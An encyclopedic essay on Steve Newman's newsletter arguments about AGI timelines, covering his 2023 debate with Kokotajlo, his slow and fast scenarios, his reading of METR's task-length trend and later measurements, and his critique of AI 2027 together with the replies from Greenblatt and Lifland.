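# Steve Newman's Second Thoughts essays on AI timelines, METR's task-length trend and AI 2027

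## Newman's starting case: missing abilities and two scenarios for AGI

Second Thoughts is a newsletter about artificial intelligence by Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded Writely, the startup that became Google Docs. Much of it concerns AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Newman has been technical founder of eight startups and, according to his profile at the Roots of Progress Institute, turned to AI on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. He started the newsletter that year under the name Am I Stronger Yet? He is also chairman and president of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank that tries to clarify hard questions about AI.

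Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed meaning, so any date for it depends on a definition. Newman gives his in *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, which he posted on 6 January 2025 and also put on the discussion forum LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively take over more than 95% of economic activity from people, including jobs that do not exist yet. He chose that threshold because he thinks seriously world-changing effects might begin at about that point.

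This standard is demanding. An AI that does a job well but costs more than the worker fails it, as does one that handles every desk job but no nursing or plumbing. Other forecasters use less demanding milestones. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, he expected AI to reach that milestone first, then become able to overpower humanity, then become able to do 99% of all the tasks people did in 2023, and finally replace people in those tasks. He guessed that the first three steps would happen within a single year. On that view, the choice of definition hardly matters until the last step, but it can shift the date by many years for anyone who expects AI to spread unevenly from coding to other work.

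### The argument of 2023

In *The AI Progress Paradox*, from the newsletter's first year, Newman had not yet settled on an AI timeline, but wrote that his time unit appeared to be "decades", not "years". He admitted that this felt foolhardy, because people had often declared a task far beyond AI just before AI did it.

Newman set out his reasons at length in November 2023, in a comment on LessWrong, where he posts as snewman. The forum had just published *AI Timelines* (2023), a written dialogue in which three forecasters compared their estimates of how long it would take until AI could replace people in 99% of remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40. Newman disagreed with Kokotajlo and thought it "highly unlikely" that AI could do this within four years.

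Newman's test case was a software project that takes a reasonably skilled engineer one week. He conceded that such projects might make up less than 1% of remote jobs, but he supposed that more than 1% of remote jobs demand at least as much cognitive ability. If so, an AI that cannot complete the project cannot do 99% of remote jobs.

He then named two abilities that the project requires and language models lacked. One was long-term memory. A model retains new information only while it fits in the limited text the model can read at once, whereas an engineer a few days into a project remembers the plan, which designs were rejected and why. The other was a habit of exploratory, iterative work. Models were trained to produce a finished text in a single pass, with no planning, drafts or revisions, and Newman did not believe that anyone short of a strongly superhuman intellect could write a week's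 worth of software that way.

Developers already had workarounds for both. They could store notes outside the model and feed the relevant ones back to it, prompt it to reason in steps, or run it in a loop with a tool such as AutoGPT. Newman thought these resembled the rigid, hand-built methods of an earlier era of AI, which tended to fail in messy real situations. He also did not expect another round or two of scaling to supply the missing abilities, because models train on internet data, which includes an enormous amount of finished writing and code but very little record of how people produced it over days or weeks of false starts. He concluded that recent fast progress had covered tasks a person can do quickly and by intuition, and that others were wrongly extending the trend to everything else.

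Newman drew part of his argument from his own life. Erdil had imagined AI systems that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still cannot do an engineer's job, and Kokotajlo had asked what would go wrong. Newman won silver at the olympiad twice in high school, and by then he had been programming for almost ten years. By his account, he would still have been little use to an engineering team, because he did not know how to plan a project, organise a codebase or work out what a badly written requirements document really meant.

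Kokotajlo had blamed the modest economic value of language models on "schlep", the tedious labour of turning a model into a working product. Newman also asked why, if schlep were the only problem, nobody had shown a model completing a substantial software project even once under favourable laboratory conditions. Kokotajlo partly conceded the point. He did not think the systems of 2023 could replace 99% of remote jobs even with a century of schlep, but he did think they could be producing at least ten times as much economic value.

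Both men thought AI needed new abilities, but they disagreed about how hard these would be to develop. Kokotajlo agreed that there would be no AGI without progress on memory and exploratory work. He thought this progress had already begun and expected much more within one to three years. If four years went by without it, he said, he would admit to having been "totally wrong about something." He thought the methods Newman dismissed as hacks might work well enough after a few years of tinkering. He also thought models lost track during long chains of thought because nobody had trained them to produce such chains. He pointed out that raw language models had made poor chatbots too, until companies trained them on human feedback.

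Newman's answer narrowed the dispute considerably. He would not confidently argue that the problems would remain unsolved in 2030, only that solutions usable in the field were unlikely by 2027. New techniques would take time to find, refine, scale up and turn into products. He invoked Hofstadter's Law, which says that things take longer than expected even when you allow for the law itself. Kokotajlo replied that his median already included such an allowance. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, and had doubled the wait to get 2027. He conceded that he might not have allowed enough, but disagreed that the law could justify adding ten years. He argued that it applies to plans, where someone imagines a series of steps and forgets what can go wrong, whereas his longer timelines rested on extending measured trends. Newman agreed about the trends, and wrote that his position was essentially that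 Kokotajlo's short scenarios did not allow for enough delay.

That is a much smaller claim than "decades", and the 2023 argument supports it better. A list of missing abilities gives a reason to doubt a date four years away, but almost no information about how long the abilities will take to arrive. Newman acknowledged this, saying that for dates beyond five years his intuition was closer to Erdil's but he had nothing coherent to add.

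Progress also differed between the two missing abilities. Within a year of the exchange, OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had got round the shortage of data by having models generate chains of thought and reinforcing the ones that led to correct answers. This was close to what Kokotajlo had predicted, at least for problems with checkable answers. On long-term memory, Newman could still write in January 2025 that he saw no obvious progress, though a workaround may achieve more than he allowed. The later essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* sketches how a team of AIs might run a long software project, with managers dividing up the work and everyone keeping records good enough that no single agent has to remember the whole. It concludes that this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month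 project so cleanly might take two months, but that it could succeed for a surprisingly large class of software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, on software engineering (SWE), appeared before Newman's four years were up. Its title alone suggests that the week-long project is no longer a safe example of what AI cannot do, if the result is easy to check.

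Cotra returned to the thread about a year after the dialogue with mixed feelings. AI agents had improved on tasks that take a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected, and her timelines had shortened. But the agents were still useless to her personally, and she wrote in *AI Timelines* that her intuitions about whether benchmark results would carry over into real work were somewhat closer to Newman's.

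### A slow path and a fast one

By January 2025, o3, the successor to o1, had scored so well on difficult mathematics and programming tests that many people thought AGI was near. Newman responded with two scenarios, the slowest he could make a good argument for and the fastest he could describe "with a straight face". The slow scenario leaves aside wars, other catastrophes and a deliberate pause.

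In the slow scenario, making models larger and training them on more text yields less and less progress, because good data is scarce and the cost is hard to justify. Reasoning models keep improving, but only at what Newman calls encapsulated tasks, meaning self-contained problems with clear instructions and checkable answers. Their training depends on such answers and generalises poorly beyond them. Problems that take a person more than a few hours are especially hard, since they require choosing among a vast range of possible steps, and nobody knows how to train the necessary judgement, or "taste", into a model.

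As a result, agents in the slow scenario are weak. An agent here is an AI that people can trust to pursue a goal more or less on its own for an extended time. The slow scenario's agents are bad at finding the information they need, moving between subtasks and deciding when to change the plan, and they fall for scams. Newman expected pundits in this scenario to keep announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030.

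Workers adapt by separating out self-contained parts of their jobs and handing those to AI. The rest of each job then limits the gain, a rule known as Amdahl's Law. The scenario is slow because the same limit holds inside the AI companies, where AI makes the researchers looking for the next big idea about twice as fast but does not come up with the idea itself. Each new model is also more complicated to train than the last, and investors may pull back for a while. By 2035 AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, and it has upended some companies and job markets, but "the overall order of things is not drastically altered". The scenario ends there, without AGI and without a date for its arrival.

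The fast scenario starts from the same shortage of data, but synthetic (machine-generated) data proves good enough to train better and better models, so a company with enough computing power can make all the data it needs. Building the systems that generate data and train models is also some of the easiest work to hand to AI, so researchers become more productive early and the gains compound. Computing power can then substitute for both data and talent, which makes it the only input that progress requires. Companies can run many experiments in parallel wherever there is electricity, so they don't need one gigantic data centre.

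Newman describes an awkward middle period before AI takes over the research, when it is far better than people at self-contained mathematics and coding but still poor at, for example, setting a research agenda. Human creativity remains a bottleneck, but AI designs, runs and evaluates so many experiments that the companies stumble on discoveries they would otherwise have missed. Some of these discoveries let AI keep and revise its own notes and learn continuously, whether over 500 sales pitches or several days of work on one hard problem. Agents become useful in 2026, and their use spreads quickly, including in AI development.

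The fast scenario also requires AI to handle messy problems that can't be separated from their real-world context. Newman writes that he has "no clear idea how this might be accomplished on a fast timeline", and includes this step because the scenario fails without it. In the slow scenario, AI lacks this ability until 2035. Much of the difference between the two scenarios therefore depends on whether someone works out how to provide it soon.

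The rest depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and a LessWrong commenter challenged the slow scenario's factor of two. The commenter thought it fairly likely that scaling up existing methods could soon make a company's research staff as productive as if they worked ten times faster. Another replied that research is limited by computing power and the taste of a few senior people, that tricks which work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and that AI short of AGI might double the pace at most. The first answered that most of the labour in AI research is engineering, and estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of the time, each running a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to a salary. That estimate doesn't address whether the models could do the work, and the two commenters agreed that this was one of their real disagreements.

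### From two years to the end of 2028

Newman estimates a date for the fast scenario by counting breakthroughs. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and he expected o3 in January 2025, 22 months later, which he rounds to two years. He sees arguably just one major breakthrough in that time, training models with reinforcement learning on synthetic chains of thought. He thinks AGI needs at least several more, so it should take at least twice as long, or about four years, which gives a date of the end of 2028. Bigger budgets and help from AI might speed up progress, but the companies have used up the easy resources (ready-made data, existing chips, engineers they could hire from elsewhere) and are moving into territory they understand less well. Newman assumes these effects roughly cancel out.

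Newman allows for an earlier date only if more or less all of three lucky things happen. First, several major, unanticipated advances would have to arrive within about two years, each at least as important as the one behind o1, and preferably in continuous learning, messy tasks and long-range planning. Second, ordinary improvements in training would have to cross hidden thresholds and suddenly make models much better at planning or at resisting trickery. Third, algorithms would have to become more efficient extremely fast, because chip factories could not otherwise supply enough computing power to put advanced AI to work everywhere.

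The table starts from January 2025, assuming that breakthroughs come one after another. The left column uses one breakthrough a year, the rate Newman says AGI within three or four years would require. The middle column uses the interval he observed. The right column uses three years, as a reading of the slow scenario's "every few years".

| Breakthroughs still needed | One every 12 months | One every 22 months | One every 36 months |
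|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | January 2027 | September 2028 | January 2031 |
| 3 | January 2028 | July 2030 | January 2034 |
| 4 | January 2029 | May 2032 | January 2037 |

Newman's date of the end of 2028 fits two breakthroughs at the observed pace, and two is a low reading of "several". Three would have to arrive about 1.4 times as fast as before to meet that date, and four nearly twice as fast. The date is defensible as the earliest for a deliberately fast scenario, but the estimates span ten years, and both the interval between breakthroughs and the number still needed are uncertain. The interval is based on a single case. The number comes from a list of things AI does badly, and one technique might fix several of them. Newman himself grants that an AI's speed and its ability to try a problem a thousand times might make up for a weakness that nobody fixes.

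It is also unclear what counts as a breakthrough. Newman accepts in a footnote that one might involve no new technique and simply be the moment when gradual progress crosses a threshold that nobody had noticed. Threshold effects are then both one of the three strokes of luck and a source of breakthroughs in the ordinary count, and no one can count them in advance. The commenter who expected rapid automation of research similarly said that full automation would probably need some new components, but that these might look like no more of a breakthrough than the discovery that one can run a language model in a loop.

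The count still has some merit, because Newman names the abilities he has in mind and follows the scenarios with a list of signs to watch for in 2025 and 2026, so readers can check whether they have appeared. Some of his commenters also saw the same gap. One argued that AI had made roughly no progress in reliability or original ideas from GPT-3 through to o1, and had felt just short of real autonomy at every stage. Another disagreed strongly and pointed to METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. On its tests, the best public models of the time kept up with professional programmers on tasks of up to about an hour but did worse on longer ones. Task length, unlike a breakthrough, can be measured from one model to the next.

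## How the essays read benchmarks and METR's task-length trend

A measure of that kind addresses one of Newman's complaints about how people track AI. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Models now master a new benchmark soon after it appears, so someone writes a harder one, and scores on the two can't be compared. Newman pointed out that someone might have used speech recognition scores up to 2013 to estimate the scores of 2015, but couldn't have used them to predict that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. It was also impossible to forecast how the AIs of 2027 would score, because nobody had yet written tests hard enough to challenge them.

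He also doubted that high scores showed much practical ability. By 2018 language models beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, explained such results by arguing that computers overtake people when someone finds a different way of doing a task. Multiplying thousand-digit numbers takes a person weeks, because the brain did not evolve for it, and takes a phone almost no time. Chess suits people somewhat better, and the best programs combine brute-force search with neural networks that supply some judgement. Newman thought bar exams and hard mathematics tests were turning out to be like chess, with models making up for weak judgement through speed and memorised knowledge. The tasks left to people were mostly ones like running a company or managing a large project, and he thought this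 was probably because "the easier something is to measure, the easier it is to automate".

Newman did not know whether AI judgement was still improving. Language models might have made a single leap in judgement that developers had been exploiting ever since, in which case AI could need another breakthrough to handle corporate strategy. If judgement was still improving, AI might soon surpass people at such work, as it had at chess. Many benchmark scores had jumped from near 0 to near 100 in a short time. Newman suspected that running a company was a different sort of challenge, but he could not rule out the same jump there.

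### How METR built its trend line

In March 2025 METR proposed a scale that does not run out when models master a test. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person. No existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of early 2025, so they combined three sets of tasks:

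- 66 short tasks known as SWAA, each a single step in a software developer's work that takes between 1 and 30 seconds
- HCAST, a collection of self-contained tasks with unambiguous instructions and a simple scoring rule
- RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours

Together they run from 1 second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

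METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. Each model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. If *t* is the time the task takes a person, the predicted chance is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is *h*, the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage by how long they take people. The model itself usually works several times faster.

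GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds, GPT-4 about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 50 minutes. The horizon had grown 1,500-fold in six years, doubling about every seven months. Steady doubling fitted the data far better than the straight line and hyperbola METR also tried. If the trend continued and held for real software work, within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

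Newman thought METR's task-length trend was perhaps the first rigorous way to forecast how fast AI improves at real tasks. He disagreed with readers who took it as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. One passage he quoted, from an article in *Nature*, repeated the projection about month-long tasks without mentioning that it concerned software engineering.

### Four gaps between the tasks and real work

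Newman's spring 2025 essay on the study gave four reasons for caution. One was that METR's tasks came mainly from software and related technical fields, where models do especially well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often handle a 50-minute coding task, but it failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that a person can often solve in minutes. Leading models have since largely mastered those puzzles. Newman added that AI might also improve more slowly in other fields, much as wind turbines fall in price more slowly than transistors. METR's follow-up work in other fields found similar exponential trends at very different levels, which is evidence against slower improvement, at least in the fields METR could measure.

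Another was tidiness. METR had scored its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness on a scale up to 16. The mean was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found a fairly consistent trend across the messiness levels it had, but Newman replied that none of the tasks was very messy. As far as he could tell, few if any involved negotiating with a supplier or hunting for information on a company's internal network. He had discussed the skills this leaves out in an earlier essay, *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*

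Newman also objected that the people METR timed were unfamiliar with the work. METR had tested this by giving contractors tasks that its own engineers had already done as part of their jobs. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, so Newman concluded that a 50-minute task for a contractor might take someone who knew the code only 3 to 10 minutes. METR accepts the general point, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer.

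Finally, Newman argued that 50% success is far from mastery. The horizon for 80% success was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 10 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Taken at face value, a curve that steep implies that the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, or about 15 seconds for the same model. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

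A commenter objected that Newman's wording made it sound as if AI could do half the tasks and leave the other half to people. If AI had an even chance of success on every task, nobody could divide the work that way. METR's later results for OpenAI's GPT-5 fall between these two cases. On tasks near its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

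### Turning the gaps into years

Newman converted two of these gaps into a delay. He multiplied the factor of five for 80% reliability by a factor of ten for knowing the context, roughly the middle of the range from 5 to 18. Closing the resulting 50-fold gap takes about 5.6 doublings of the horizon, or 40 months at seven months per doubling.

Adding that to the original five years gives a little over eight. Newman then allowed perhaps "multiple years" more for messy tasks and for work outside software, for a minimum of ten years until AI is fully human-level at a broad range of tasks. Only the first eight years are based on METR's measurements. He acknowledged in a footnote that the context factor might already include some of the messiness, so part of the allowance could be counted twice.

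A LessWrong commenter challenged the factor of ten, arguing that the contractors were at such a large disadvantage because METR's staff had brought months of background knowledge to short tasks. On a month-long task, the commenter said, a newcomer has time to learn the context, so existing knowledge would speed up the work by only a factor of two to four, or hardly at all. Newman agreed that the factor should shrink as tasks grow, but was not sure he should drop it altogether.

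The table repeats his calculation with smaller context factors and a four-month doubling time, keeping the factor of five for reliability.

| Context factor | Total gap | Doublings needed | Delay at 7 months each | Delay at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5.6 | 40 months | 23 months |
| 4 | 20 | 4.3 | 30 months | 17 months |
| 2 | 10 | 3.3 | 23 months | 13 months |
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 16 months | 9 months |

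With a context factor of two and the faster doubling time, the delay falls from more than three years to just over one. Newman noted in the comments that if the context factor shrinks as tasks get longer, AI would be improving faster relative to experienced staff than METR's trend line shows. Suppose an insider is ten times as fast as a contractor on a 50-minute task but only twice as fast on a month-long one. An AI whose horizon grows from the first task to the second has improved 200-fold measured in contractors' time, but 1,000-fold in insiders' time.

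Newman had also written that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. A commenter called this "quite wrong", arguing that anyone who would have moved their forecast later on learning that month-long tasks were 20 years away must move it earlier on learning that they are five years away, or perhaps two and a half. The commenter also thought that an AI able to do what a smart intern does in the first month would be strong evidence that AGI was only a few years off. Another reader disputed the comparison with an intern, saying that month-long versions of METR's tasks would call for something more like a brilliant programmer who can barely talk to colleagues or look for missing information.

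The first objection is logically correct, and the second doesn't change that. A reader can doubt that tidy software tasks resemble an intern's job and still learn something from how fast AI is mastering them.

### Why o3 changed his conclusion

Newman had planned to end the essay by saying that AGI, on any strong definition, almost certainly could not arrive within five years. On METR's trend, AI would need about that long just to reach 50% success on tidy, month-long software tasks, and AGI is much more demanding.

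The week before Newman published, METR released a preliminary result for OpenAI's o3. Its horizon was about an hour and a half, compared with 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and significantly above the long-run trend. The original paper had already noted faster growth since 2024, but it was hard to distinguish from noise. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's authors, now guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which companies can use for training, and every seven months on more realistic ones. AI 2027, a forecast that draws on the same measurements, also projected a doubling time well below seven months.

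At the faster rate, models could reach the month-long milestone by 2027, and Newman gave up his plan to rule out AGI within five years. In the comments, he calculated that going from hour-and-a-half tasks to month-long ones would take about 24 months at 3.5 months per doubling. If AGI followed two years later, it would arrive in 2029, within the five years. He then noticed that he had forgotten the step from 50% to 80% reliability, which adds about eight months at that rate.

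### The trend since then

METR's later results have followed the faster rate. tdo (2025) collected the figures for GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, in *tdko's Shortform*. The figures for the two Claude Opus models come from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written after she joined METR. Faisal (2026) repeats a report by The Information about GPT-6 Astra in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

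| Model | METR's result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

Going from 54 minutes to 40 hours takes five and a half doublings. At the old rate, models would have needed until spring 2028.

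Estimates of the doubling time fell as results came in. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and *METR Time Horizons* calculated from the update that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, the figure Faisal gives for November. At that pace a horizon of one working month is about seven months away, so Newman's date of 2027 for the milestone looks sound.

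The longest time horizons are the least certain. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours and the model could already do 14 of them at least some of the time. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

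Two reanalyses support the growth rate more than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

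Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard to achieve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less impressive than it looked, but it cannot explain the growth since o3, all of which is above 30 minutes.

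### Tasks inside the AI companies

By late 2026 the companies were publishing data on the realistic work that Newman had wanted to see measured. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at tasks set by the company's own researchers. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

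OpenAI published new figures in November in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the process of running a trained model. That failure does not fit the simple view that AI has mastered coding but not judgement.

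These figures imply a 50% horizon of very roughly two to four hours, which is 10 to 20 times shorter than the working week METR reported for GPT-6 Astra. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success. He compares the companies' data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks for the same models. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than the one from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than the one from Google's data, which come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

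The two sides of this comparison were derived differently. Naam's benchmark horizons are not METR measurements but estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded, and excluded uncertain cases. It sorted tasks by "the estimated time a human would take". If that human is one of OpenAI's own researchers, Newman's context factor of 5 to 18 applies almost in full, because an insider's advantage is greatest on tasks of a few minutes. Dividing the 33-fold gap by that factor would leave a gap of only about two- to sevenfold.

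Naam lists three objections from critics: the index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some tasks are impossible. The third is especially serious at 80% success, because no model could reach that rate if more than one in five tasks were impossible at every length. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because Anthropic has published less and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

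Naam's stronger evidence is his finding that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. A fixed handicap, such as missing context, cannot explain the slower growth, because it lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. Kwa's guess of two doubling times could explain it. So could a change in what researchers ask for, since OpenAI also found that its staff were delegating longer and higher-level work. Four months is too short to distinguish between these explanations.

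Other tests of realistic work also found AI falling short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR will have to give the same tasks to later models to find out whether this kind of judgement is improving, and how fast.

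## The critique of AI 2027, the replies and what Newman withdrew

AI 2027 is a forecast of how AI could surpass people at all intellectual work within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published it in April 2025. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and greatly speed it up. This leads to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, around December 2027. Supporting papers explain the model behind the dates.

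AI 2027 tells a story that moves faster than its authors' median forecasts. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave events a 20% chance of moving at least that fast. For the superhuman coder, an early milestone in the model, three sets of estimates had medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. Lifland thought 2027 or 2028 was the most likely year for it, but a long tail of slower outcomes makes the median later.

Newman's timelines were substantially longer, but he thought AI 2027 contained the best-researched argument for short ones. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, posted the same month, he looked for the assumptions that argument depends on most.

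### How a century becomes two years

Newman describes the model as a path through five milestones:

- saturating RE-Bench, which means an average score of 1.5 on five of that benchmark's research tasks; the authors took this to match the best human coders and expected it in 2026
- a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply
- a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies
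- a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human at AI research
- ASI

AI 2027 estimated how long the work between each pair of milestones would take people without AI help. It assumed that computing power would keep growing at its recent pace during the gap between RE-Bench and the superhuman coder, but not during the later gaps. It then estimated how much AI would speed up the work, using the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is the ratio of the pace of AI research and development with AI's help to the pace without it. It put the multiplier at 1.03 to 1.3 in early 2025, 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent one and 2,000 for ASI.

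The table divides the human-only time for each of the last three gaps by the multiplier at its start.

| From | To | Human-only time | Starting multiplier | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | ASI | 95 years | 250 | 5 months |

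In this way, 117 years of human research shrink to about 22 months. This is an illustration, not the model's output, because the model uses probability distributions instead of single numbers and its multiplier rises during each gap. Dividing instead by the multiplier at the end of each gap gives a total of about three months.

The long human-only times are largely educated guesses. Lifland explained in the comments that he reached the 95 years by measuring each gap in doublings of the total research effort so far. He reasoned that the gap to ASI takes about one and a half times as many doublings as the gap before it. Each doubling requires as much work as all previous research combined, so 50% more doublings can take five times as long.

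Newman praised AI 2027 for being so open about its reasoning, but he did not accept its result as strong evidence for any particular year. Most of the guesses build on earlier ones, so confidence in the final date should be much lower than confidence in any single step.

### Four reasons to expect a slower path

Newman also gave four reasons why the forecast might be too fast. One was that its model simplifies AI research. Besides running experiments, companies collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and they may need outside experts to judge output in fields such as law. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. For example, if nobody can reliably score an AI's answers to subjective questions, a company will struggle to improve those answers quickly, however well it has automated everything else.

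Another was Amdahl's Law, the limit that also holds back research in his slow scenario. If AI accelerates a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole process becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Even if *s* is infinite, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). A 2,000-fold speed-up therefore requires the unaccelerated share to be under 0.05%, which is less than one hour in a 2,000-hour working year.

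| Multiplier | Unaccelerated share must be below | Hours in a 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 400 |
| 25 | 4% | 80 |
| 250 | 0.4% | 8 |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

In the comments, Newman imagined 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of AI research. He supposed that AI was vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but gave little help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can become at most 100 times faster. The 40 activities lower that limit further, to about 71 times if each takes 0.1% of the time and AI speeds it up only tenfold.

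AI 2027 had anticipated a version of this objection. It imagined an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, a task that takes half of researchers' time. It argued that progress could still more than double, because each experiment would teach the researchers more. Newman replied that this works only if better choices can make up for every slow activity, which he doubted. He also expected AI to learn to run experiments well before it learned to choose them. Lifland disagreed about that order and thought there were already early signs that AI could take over some of the choosing.

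Newman also objected that the forecast relied on benchmarks of tidy software tasks. He invoked Hofstadter's Law again, arguing that building ASI would be an extremely complex project and that the model reduces it to a few steps.

### What Greenblatt and Lifland answered

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who did not co-write AI 2027, replied that Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as the best people at the whole job, including any activity that would otherwise hold up the work. Newman's ten hard-to-automate activities can delay the arrival of such a system but cannot slow research afterwards, because a system that still fails at them has not reached the milestone. Lifland's comments supported this reading.

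Greenblatt also argued that fast copies relieve bottlenecks even where AI is no better than people. A superhuman AI researcher in the model runs 30 times as fast as a person, in 30 times as many copies. If it only matched people's skill at the ten stubborn activities, and extra copies didn't help, it would still finish them 30 times as fast. That would raise Newman's limit from 100 to 3,000.

Newman answered that speed is little use when quality is too low, so many very fast AIs that choose bad experiments might not be worth much. That is true of AI that hasn't yet reached the milestone, but Greenblatt's point was about AI that has.

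Thinking faster does not make a training run finish sooner, however, and Greenblatt agreed that a shortage of computing power could matter a great deal. He thought better choice of experiments might largely overcome it. In his rough estimate, the median employee of an AI company gets a tenth as much out of a given amount of computing power as the best employee. An AI that exceeded the best employee by twice that gap would then get 100 times as much out of it as the best employee. The estimate extends a pattern among people far beyond the human range, and Greenblatt's only support for this was that the gains show no sign of slowing within that range. He thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance he expected slower progress than AI 2027 forecast.

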